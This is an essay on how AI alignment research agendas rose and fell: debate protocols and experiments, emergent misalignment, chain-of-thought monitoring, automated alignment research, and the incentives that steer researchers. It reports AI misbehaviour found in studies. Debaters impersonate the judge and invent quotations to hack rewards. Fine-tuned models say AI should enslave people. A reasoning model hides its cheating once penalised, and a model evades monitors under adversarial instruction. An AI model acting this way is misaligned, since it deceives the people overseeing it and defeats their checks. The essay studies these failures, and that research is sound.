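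Suppose Alice argues dishonestly that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none below some dividing point and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false but not which. He can give each a probability of one half, which is too low to support Alice's conclusion. Alice can't reliably show that either probability is wrong unless she knows where the factors are. She loses if she can't find an error in Bob's estimates, whereas in the old game Bob lost if he couldn't find the error in her argument. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that Bob can make such estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses.

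An honest Alice, however, needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. If errors are independent, these small doubts leave only about a 37% chance that every step is true. If the argument needed only 900 of the steps to be true, the same doubts would leave it more than 99% likely to hold.

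If an honest Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when her claim is true. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, and Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when the steps rest on imprecise human judgements. That is reasonable for a policy report but less so for mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

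Theorists are still revising debate protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol and credits prover-estimator debate with progress on the problem of obfuscated arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with one prover instead of two.

### A safety case built on debate

Even a perfect debate protocol would not show that a trained model is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at AISI, sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The setting in this sketch is an AI company where an AI agent does research and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest.

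The developer would need evidence that the agent has become good at debate, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest during use, and that the company can tolerate occasional mistakes. The agent might not become good at debate if training never led it to try the winning arguments. Buhl and her co-authors concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques", but writing it gave them a list of problems to solve. That list became the basis of the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

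*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases take their name from an established engineering practice but follow too little of that practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after developing it. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to others, because the sketch depends on how developers train the model and requires training to continue during use.

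### What the 2026 experiments found

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how cases where debate helps differ from those where it doesn't. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline had no critic. The score averaged how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones.

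The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had the critic's output to read. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

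They also found that rebuttals added nothing measurable, so one criticism gave most of the benefit. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a judge gains power because the debaters narrow their disagreement over many rounds. Kenton's 2024 study had found no benefit from extra rounds either. However, neither study trained its models to debate, and training might teach them to use the later rounds better.

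*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. One Gemini model played both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. Alice's reward was the fraction of those eight votes that went to her, and Bob's was the remaining fraction. The team used the known correct answers only to measure the effects of training.

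In the baseline, without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while Alice's solutions got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an approving critic. With Bob, her accuracy took longer to peak, at 74.7%, but then stayed high. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and a model trained on the correct answers at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. Kenton's team considered the stability more important than the higher peak, because on tasks without known answers nobody would know when to stop training.

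The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the team limited him to 150 words. With a weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Giving Alice a rebuttal made that judge more reliable, which gives some support to multi-round debate, although her rebuttals relied partly on capital letters and accusations. Wells et al. found that debate training improved solutions to maths problems but that the critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think such exploitation is probably the default unless designers restrict the players.

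Their results make debate look more useful as a training method than the earlier experiments did, but they don't establish that it rewards honesty. Bob also had trouble learning to persuade the judge of the truth when the team rewarded him for doing so, even though in theory the truth should be the easier side to argue.

Human judges have done better than model judges in recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell slightly after consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41%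 to 58% after debates but did not improve after consultancies.

Since there were only two options, 58% is not far above guessing, but it was a real improvement for people who had begun with many wrong beliefs. Models often didn't improve at all; GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Both had less room to improve than people did because they already knew most of the answers. The difference between people and models still matters, because a company that trains by debate would probably use model judges for nearly all of its training, as DeepMind did.

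### Emergent misalignment

Four other agendas grew quickly over the same years. Research on emergent misalignment began with a surprising experiment, chain-of-thought monitoring with a new kind of model, and automated alignment research with agents that could run experiments. The fourth agenda aims to get useful results from models that might be misaligned while limiting the harm they could do.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI systems should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, and less often on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected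 questions.

In a control experiment, users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause. One explanation is that the model learned from the original examples what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, and applied this to everything else it did.

Other researchers could follow up quickly because training a model on a few thousand examples takes little compute. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with the change, including one for a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Emergent misalignment can also arise from reward hacking, according to 2025 work by MacDiarmid et al. that Kenton and colleagues cite, which makes it relevant to ordinary training. If a model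 that learns to cheat on its tests also becomes worse in other ways, training methods that prevent cheating have benefits beyond their effect on test scores.

People could find this worrying without accepting a theory about superintelligence, which probably helped the agenda spread. The case for the agenda still depends on how closely deliberate training on bad examples resembles what happens by accident in a company's own training. The work on reward hacking strengthens the connection, though companies can also look for this kind of cheating and remove it.

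### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible when companies began training models to reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. On hard problems such models use the text as working memory, so someone who reads it may see a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a weaker model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks when it read that model's reasoning. When they also penalised the reasoning model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

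That experiment showed the agenda's promise and led to its main rule, which is to avoid training a model to make its reasoning look good. In mid-2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. The company's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far the model's written reasoning contains evidence of its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra with and without an incentive to evade the monitors. The Stack quotes the finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's across most output lengths.

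OpenAI said that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can behave better even if its reasoning is less readable, but researchers then have one fewer way to check whether its behaviour is really better.

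Astra's design added to the concern because it uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. The safety researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mostly that other companies would take the technique further, until models did nearly all their reasoning without writing anything people could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

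Sparse autoencoders lost support because they did badly on tests. Chain-of-thought monitoring could stop being useful even if its methods work, because it depends on companies continuing to build models that need to reason in words. A researcher who expects companies to stop building such models has a reason to switch to methods that read activations, although the current ones often produce false details.

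### Using AI to do alignment research

Automated alignment research needed agents that could plan an experiment, write the code and interpret the results. In August 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks without making it much less capable.

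The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best.

The comparison favored the agents, because the people submitted one-shot methods while the study reports the best of what the agents produced. If the agents and the people were equally skilled and their scores were normally distributed, the best of 20 attempts would beat a single attempt by nearly two standard deviations on average. Agents that can keep trying are still useful, since a company can run many of them, but their win is weak evidence that they have better ideas.

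The agents did no better starting from the human researchers' ideas than from their own. This suggests that expert guidance added little on these problems, where the agents could measure their progress with a benchmark.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is different, because some important tasks have no clear criterion of success and are hard to supervise. One example is deciding whether a benchmark for deception measures the kind of deception that matters. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then go ahead with a more capable model because they wrongly believed they had aligned it. The August study does not refute this argument, because it was deliberately limited to failures that researchers already knew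 how to measure.

### What amplification has in common with this work

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, amplification, debate and other methods of scalable oversight are based on the intuition that people can use improving AI to strengthen their own judgement. DeepMind's researchers think companies might naturally come to use one generation of models as judges when training the next. Plans for automated alignment research are similar, with each agent helping to align a more capable successor. They also have amplification's main weakness, which is that an error in one generation can affect every later one.

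Amplification and automated research differ in how people get an answer they can trust. Amplification depends on splitting a question into simple pieces, but an automated researcher usually takes on a whole problem and chooses its own way of solving it. Ought's discouraging experiments with factored cognition are therefore weak evidence about whether such agents will succeed, since nobody has to divide the agents' work into pieces that can be understood separately.

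Developers also lose the protection that breaking work into small pieces was meant to provide. In Christiano's scheme, a person would help produce the answers that the next model learned from. The agents in Anthropic's study were instead trying to raise benchmark scores, and Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned against rewarding final results in this way. The held-back benchmark and the audits were partly meant to catch methods that only looked good, but someone still had to know what to test for.

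## How newcomers, funders and laboratories move the field

An agenda can gain or lose people for reasons largely unrelated to its results. New researchers need a topic, a supervisor and a salary, and these are easier to find in some agendas than in others. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that this difference alone would fill the field with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter most.

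He imagines two computer science graduates who each get a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Christiano's group illustrated with a guarded vault. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and gets more funding. None of this requires anyone to be foolish or dishonest, since it is easy to see that Bob has finished something and very hard to measure whether his work makes a disaster less likely.

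Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones, but he assumes in the rest of his post that they aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. So he explains how a field could go wrong, but does not show that alignment research has. Debate is also an odd example of an agenda that becomes popular because it can produce small results. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists far fewer outputs for it than for sparse coding, so that ability is clearly not enough.

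### A field in which nobody learns anything

Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a tractable agenda and a hard one. Each year 80% of those on the tractable agenda stay, but only 30% of those on the hard one do, even though nobody has learned anything about which agenda is more valuable.

| Years since joining | Tractable agenda | Hard agenda | Tractable agenda's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
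| 1 | 40 | 15 | 73% |
| 2 | 32 | 4.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 1.4 | 95% |

Someone who polled the remaining researchers after three years would find near-unanimity and could easily mistake it for a considered judgement.

Real fields keep recruiting, which weakens the effect. If a new cohort of the same size arrives every year and splits evenly, the tractable agenda's share of the whole field settles at about 78%. It settles at about 69% if each cohort is 20% larger than the last, and at about 59% if cohorts double every year. In a field growing that fast, most people arrived too recently to have been driven out, so newcomers' initial choices matter more than departures. But if newcomers copy the people already there, the hard agenda's share keeps falling towards zero.

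These retention rates are invented. The table would also look the same if the people who left had discovered that the hard agenda was hopeless, so a lopsided field is not evidence that selection produced it without any learning. Even Alice learned from her failure that another year of her time on the problem would probably achieve little, though she learned little about how important the problem is.

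### Flinching, and the case for traction

Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems before anyone can select them out. He describes Carol, who notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on, so that they see no sign of anything wrong. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that working on the easier problem is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

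Wentworth expects that if someone argued Carol out of one justification, she would quickly find another. This makes his claim hard to test, because a good reason for choosing an easier problem looks the same as an excuse. The idea that near-term systems could help with the harder problem is also the basis of automated alignment research, which has serious critics but is more than a rationalisation.

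He puts most of the blame on recruitment. He says most recent newcomers came through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks it takes roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist to see a way into the core problems. He would recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the present field. This is one experienced researcher's impression, and he offers no figures.

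The usual reply is that tractability is a good reason to choose a problem. Quick experiments let researchers find out early that an idea is wrong, and people who work for years without such checks can fool themselves with elegant theories. Researchers can also make a hard problem easier to study, as they did with toy models of superposition.

Some important problems have no convenient experiment. One researcher attributed interpretability's popularity to its traction, well-defined projects and fast feedback, but added that he often argues for moving more people to problems that lack all of these. The case for moving them depends on what one more researcher would add to each area. A field with hundreds of people on tractable problems and a dozen on foundations could gain more from another theorist than from another experimenter, even if the average experimenter achieves more than the average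 theorist.

### How beginners got into interpretability

At the end of 2022, Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for people new to the field. He chose problems where he thought newcomers could most easily make progress, and said he had not focused on many important directions that were less concrete. He graded each problem by difficulty. Someone with the basic skills could finish an A-grade problem in a few days to two weeks, while a C-grade problem might take an intern two or three months. A typical problem was to reverse engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers.

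Nanda also supplied most of what a beginner would need. He wrote a guide to getting started, a long explainer of the jargon, and TransformerLens, a software library for quickly running a GPT-style model and examining its internals. His website Neuroscope showed the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in several models. Another researcher made a spreadsheet where people could claim a problem and look for collaborators. In a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said he was there partly to advertise the list. ARENA, a course in London for aspiring alignment engineers, teaches interpretability with TransformerLens and publishes its exercises online.

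A beginner could do this work on a small public model, without a laboratory's resources. A student drawn to agent foundations had no comparable library to install and no list of problems that could be finished in two weeks. The number of people Nanda's materials brought in is unknown, but the materials removed obstacles that remained for other agendas.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. Within eight months, his team at Google DeepMind had stopped prioritising basic work on sparse autoencoders. A newcomer who followed the most authoritative advice available might therefore have had to change direction twice in just over two years.

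### A bandwagon in cancer research

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura described a similar combination of tools and problems. She defined a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach. She studied the bandwagon around the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. She interviewed scientists and administrators, spent time in laboratories and collected funding figures.

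Molecular biologists played only a small part in cancer research before the mid-1970s because they could not manipulate the DNA of complex organisms. Once they could, they made the methods routine enough for others to use. By 1982 scientists could buy a manual of recipes for copying genes and order the materials from companies by mail. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, described giving the method to a student who had never sequenced anything. The student worked out about 1,000 letters of DNA in seven months.

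Researchers also needed to know what to do with the tools. Oncogene researchers supplied a theory for choosing which genes to examine and interpreting the results, and they wrote review articles suggesting many further experiments. They also gave away probes, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory had a technician working full time on requests before it handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

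Fujimura calls the result a standardised package, and argues that it spread because it gave scientists "doable" problems. Scientists can investigate a doable problem with available methods and with equipment their laboratory has or can easily get, and the answer will satisfy the people they need to satisfy. A graduate student told her that he had moved from immunology to studying an oncogene after his professor pointed out where the funding was. A senior investigator described a young professor who needs quick data for a grant application, avoids the difficult fundamental problems, and adds a little to a "well-plowed field". This professor closely resembles Bob, whom Wentworth described 36 years later.

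The US National Institutes of Health supported 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. Researchers may have relabelled some existing work, since the agency only created the category in 1983, but relabelling is unlikely to account for a nineteenfold rise in funding. According to Fujimura, by 1984 scientists were joining the bandwagon mainly because so many others had. The model above behaves the same way when newcomers copy those already in the field.

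The parallels with mechanistic interpretability are close. TransformerLens made routine the work that had once needed custom software. Public models and Google DeepMind's free sparse autoencoders served the same purpose as the mail-order probes. Researchers learned what to look for from the idea of superposition, and where to start from Nanda's list. In 2025 a funder, Schmidt Sciences, took up the job of listing problems. On its behalf, Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues from the views of about 30 researchers at 18 organisations.

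Emergent misalignment also fits the pattern, since other groups could cheaply repeat the experiment and build on it.

A bandwagon can form around a correct idea. The interest in oncogenes was justified, and in 1998 US regulators approved trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that targets the protein made by one of them. But Fujimura's account of how an approach spreads would apply equally well to a mistaken theory. Cancer researchers could eventually find out whether patients lived longer, while alignment researchers have no equivalent test yet for the systems that worry them most. A mistaken bandwagon in alignment could therefore last longer before anyone noticed the mistake.

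### Who applies for training, and who gets in

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has supported more than 500 people since late 2021. In the winter of 2023–24, it had 63 scholars, and 52% of their presentations featured interpretability. Nanda's scholars had a separate admissions process, in which they took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and their performance in the sprint influenced who was admitted to the main programme.

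An unsigned analysis of the programme's applications gives more detailed figures for summer 2026. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups most of the empirical mentors by research area. The table shows how many people applied to at least one mentor in each area and how many of those applicants a mentor ranked. Ranked applicants received an offer or a place on the waiting list.

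| Research area | Mentor streams | Applicants | Ranked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 9.4% |

Most applicants applied in several areas. About three-quarters of the 804 people who reached the final stage applied to an interpretability mentor, but even more applied in each of the other two areas. Interpretability mentors ranked a smaller proportion of their applicants than mentors in the other two areas did.

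The 41 people ranked for interpretability were 22% of everyone whom any mentor ranked. This is far below the 52% of presentations that featured interpretability, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A presentation can feature interpretability without being mainly about it, and the 2026 breakdown leaves out Nanda, who ran a separate selection. Even if he had chosen another 20 people, interpretability's share would have stayed below a third. Newcomers to this programme therefore probably spread out across research agendas between 2024 and 2026, as the field did.

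Selection rules can favour some agendas before a mentor has read an application. For the empirical track, MATS based half of each applicant's score on research skills and multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An outstanding researcher from a distant field lost a fifth of the total score. Machine-learning engineering made up 17.5% of the score and mathematics 7%. These rules are sensible for finding people who can start quickly on an existing project, but they work against the physicists Wentworth wants to recruit.

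However, 687 applicants, nearly a third of the total, said they were interested in the theory track. Mentors ranked 75 of them, and 36 received offers. Among applicants who chose the empirical track, mentors ranked 147, and 107 received offers. Many applicants chose both tracks, so these figures do not show how many fellows ended up doing theory. They do suggest that a shortage of places may hold theory back as much as a shortage of interest. Places depend on having mentors, so an agenda that loses its senior researchers also loses the people who would train new ones.

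After the main programme, about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension, depending on their mentor's endorsement and a review of their work. Wentworth would expect Alice to drop out at this point. MATS's survey of former fellows can't confirm this, because its results are published by cohort and not by research area. The survey shows that fellows value the programme partly for their careers. Of 123 respondents, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 21 with a reference from their mentor. People who were doing well were probably more likely to reply.

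Some fellows also start organisations that hire for their own agendas. One told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme, and another said the same of Timaeus. A few such founders can affect the field's job openings for years, so the early choice of mentors matters more than it would seem from the number of fellows.

### What grants asked for

Funders often name the topics they want before anyone applies. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for alignment work on deep learning systems in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. Limiting the call to deep learning excluded most agent foundations work. Open Philanthropy had already supported MIRI for years, so the call did not mean it had rejected all theoretical work, but a student looking for a fundable topic would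 have noticed which ones were listed.

In February 2025 the same foundation invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Several areas involved interpretability, including one on benchmarks for it, but others covered adversarial attacks, deceptive behaviour and some theory. Researchers were already moving towards a similar, wider mix of agendas, so the call may have reinforced that change but came too late to have started it.

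A company can both act and reverse itself faster than a foundation. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher within four years. That December it published its work on weak-to-strong generalisation and offered $10 million in grants, with support from Eric Schmidt, for research on this and other subjects, including interpretability and scalable oversight. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

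No experiment had refuted the team's ideas. Its main paper, published five months earlier, had reported promising but limited results. Arb Research's 2025 survey found only four outputs on weak-to-strong generalisation, though this may understate how much of the work continued, since some of the team's members pursued related research elsewhere. Losing the most prominent employer of its researchers probably harmed the agenda more than any result did.

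Governments can instead try to bring in people whom the usual training route would miss. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to do this, inviting proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics, cryptography and learning theory as well as from machine learning. The project started with £15 million, and by February 2026 further contributions, including some from OpenAI, had raised the total to about £27 million.

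The $160 million grant to Resolution is four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its whole 2025 call, and part of it supports agent foundations. That support doesn't fit a simple version of Wentworth's argument, that funders reward only people who already have outputs. But Resolution also promises to use AI to speed up theory, so its funders may be betting that the subject will become tractable rather than accepting that it is slow.

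### Does interpretability serve the companies' products?

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous forum writer plex (2024) suggested a less flattering reason for the growth of interpretability research. The United States spent up to 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race, and landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as hitting a chosen city with a missile. Plex argued that companies similarly welcome interpretability because seeing inside a model could help them find inefficiencies and build better products. Researchers can meanwhile believe that they are working purely on safety.

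The argument holds only if companies profited from interpretability, or at least expected to. The main example in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* is Hyena, a more efficient language-model design whose creators tested it partly on interpretability benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because a design its creators call promising may never reach a product. During the years of fastest growth, nobody could name a major improvement in a commercial model that depended on reverse engineering. Interpretability may have improved engineers' intuitions in hard-to-trace ways, but companies rarely pay for research mainly because it might do that.

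Other safety work was much more useful to laboratories than interpretability. Training on human ratings turned language models into chat products, and red-teaming helped make those products safe to sell. In Silva's count, papers on attacking, constraining and evaluating models multiplied far faster between 2020 and 2025 than papers on interpreting them. This is roughly the pattern to expect if commercial value was driving the choice of topics, and it counts against commercial value as the main reason for interpretability's rise. Commercial value better explains the growth of work on "obedience", meaning methods that make models do what people ask, which plex's post also complains about.

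Job prospects may matter more than products. Looking back on the post, plex noted that commenters had raised two other explanations, that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and that laboratories find it easy to evaluate. A student who spends a year on interpretability learns to handle large models and write research code, which can help them get a job at a company even if the research fails. A year on the foundations of agency helps less with finding such a job. Oncogene research, like interpretability, improved job prospects, and a postdoctoral student told Fujimura that it would definitely get him a job at a university or in industry.

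This explanation is plausible and doesn't require companies to want anything unusual. But cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering may choose interpretability for that reason.

The product motive has become stronger since plex wrote. In 2026 interpretability helped Anthropic trace the cause of Claude's unexpected answers in Russian, a fault that any company would want to fix. Investors have also put money into Goodfire, founded in 2024 to sell interpretability tools. It raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The 2025 investment came a month after DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders. The investors were backing interpretability in general and future products, so those results need not have deterred them, but they were clearly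 not acting on the same evidence as the DeepMind team. Their money can help explain interpretability's continued growth but not its initial rise, because most of it arrived after the agenda was well established.

Wentworth makes a different charge, that companies favor safety views that let them keep building. He imagines a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI and consults two safety thinkers. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing ahead, while the other's views could be stretched to justify continuing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy, and a still more convenient version spreads among the staff. Even if no such meeting took place, a company that accepted MIRI's conclusions would have to stop building, so companies will employ people to pursue agendas that assume building can continue.

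### Did it depend on a few admired people?

Hendrycks complained that alignment researchers took up interpretability out of "genius worship" of Olah. Olah did have unusual influence. He led the Circuits work, co-founded Anthropic, and wrote the description of interpretability in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, so the person whose work defined the agenda also helped tell applicants what a major funder wanted. This is normal in a small field, where the best-known expert is the obvious person to ask, but it meant that one researcher's taste could influence newcomers through several channels at once.

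Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also publicly argued in 2025 that interpretability should succeed before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a playful account of the field's early successes, called Olah a superstar and wrote that tens of millions of dollars had poured in, but gave no breakdown. Such descriptions show that outsiders had heard of interpretability and its leaders, but not that people joined the field because they admired those leaders.

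Many newcomers still wanted to work on interpretability after Nanda publicly gave up on its most ambitious version in 2025. About three-quarters of the finalists for MATS's summer 2026 programme applied to an interpretability mentor, not counting applications to Nanda himself. This suggests that interest did not depend mainly on endorsements like his, but the evidence is imperfect because Nanda still recommended other kinds of interpretability and Olah had not withdrawn his support. By 2026 the agenda also had tools, courses, jobs and investors, and it could probably have continued without any one person's support.

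Agent foundations fared much worse on the same test because it depended heavily on one organisation, MIRI. When MIRI lost confidence in it, the agenda also lost its main employer and much of its recruiting. Prestige probably matters most early, before an agenda has anything else to attract people.

### What is counted and what is only reported

There are figures for applications, grants and investments, and anyone can inspect the tutorials and the software. But the claims about motives rest on testimony. Wentworth infers the flinch from conversations, plex infers commercial influence from who benefits, and Hendrycks was describing a culture he disliked. Each may be right about some people, but none shows how many.

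Better records could test the selection argument more directly than the others. The analysis by MATS (2026) draws on applications from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations and former fellows' publications. If someone linked these to each fellow's research area and later jobs, measured retention rates could replace the invented ones of 80% and 30%. If theory fellows turned out to stay as long as interpretability fellows, theory's small size would have to come mostly from who enters the field and how many places there are for them.

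## How to judge whether a shift follows the evidence

Retention records could show how many people each agenda loses, but not whether they had good reasons to leave. Judging that requires examining each shift separately to find out what researchers knew when they moved. A shift follows the evidence if researchers learned something that made the old agenda look worse or the new one better, and would otherwise have stayed. Nobody can observe what they would have done without that evidence, so all the available tests are indirect.

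### When people moved, and who moved first

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If researchers left an agenda before the result that supposedly refuted it, that result cannot be why they left. But publication dates are a poor guide to what people knew, as Christiano's early doubts about amplification show. People can also learn of a finding long after others did. When people argued over SAEs trained on networks with random weights, a participant in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that Anthropic had already tried this for its 2023 paper. Anyone who knew that had less to learn from the later criticism.

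Even when a result comes before a shift in interest, it may not have caused the shift. A new funding call or a wave of job offers can arrive in the same month as a negative result.

It also helps to know who left a method first. People who work on a method see its unpublished failed runs and usually have a reputation invested in it. If they leave before everyone else, they have probably learned something about the method. If newcomers leave first and the experts follow, fashion is a likelier explanation. Google DeepMind's team worked on SAEs for much of a year before giving them a lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written by some of the researchers who ran the study of 113 datasets, calls their results discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

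This test works better when researchers leave an agenda than when they take one up, because the inventors of a method are always the first to be enthusiastic about it. Experts also talk to each other, and the DeepMind and 113-dataset teams shared members, so the two teams did not change their minds fully independently.

### The choice of baseline

In the same post, the researchers describe repeatedly being "initially tricked" by promising results for SAEs. The improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong competing method. People who want a new method to succeed rarely spend as long improving its rivals, so the first comparisons in any agenda probably make the new method look better than it is. When interest moves towards a method, it helps to ask what the method beat and how hard anyone had tried to make the alternative work.

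When a baseline matches or beats an SAE, the conclusion to draw depends on the kind of baseline. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made this point in an exchange with Nanda about the DeepMind results. Interpretability as a whole looks less necessary if searching the training data works as well as an SAE, but only SAEs look worse if another way of interpreting activations works better. Marks counted a linear probe as a method from outside interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it finds. On that view, the probes' better results should lower people's opinion of the whole field, and he thought this was true of some of the evidence that had turned Nanda against SAEs.

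Insisting on baselines also has a drawback. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of examining a model's internals while competing with methods that skip it. Work then survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. *Toy Models of Superposition* beat no baseline on any practical task, and a field that required this of every paper would have had no reason to publish it.

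### Casper's dated predictions

After an agenda disappoints, many people remember having expected it to. A prediction published in advance guards against this. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, who had written a twelve-part critique of interpretability from an engineer's point of view, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, which scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and he scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII*. The table paraphrases his predictions, and Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his wording.

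| What the paper would contain | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Changes in behaviour from turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
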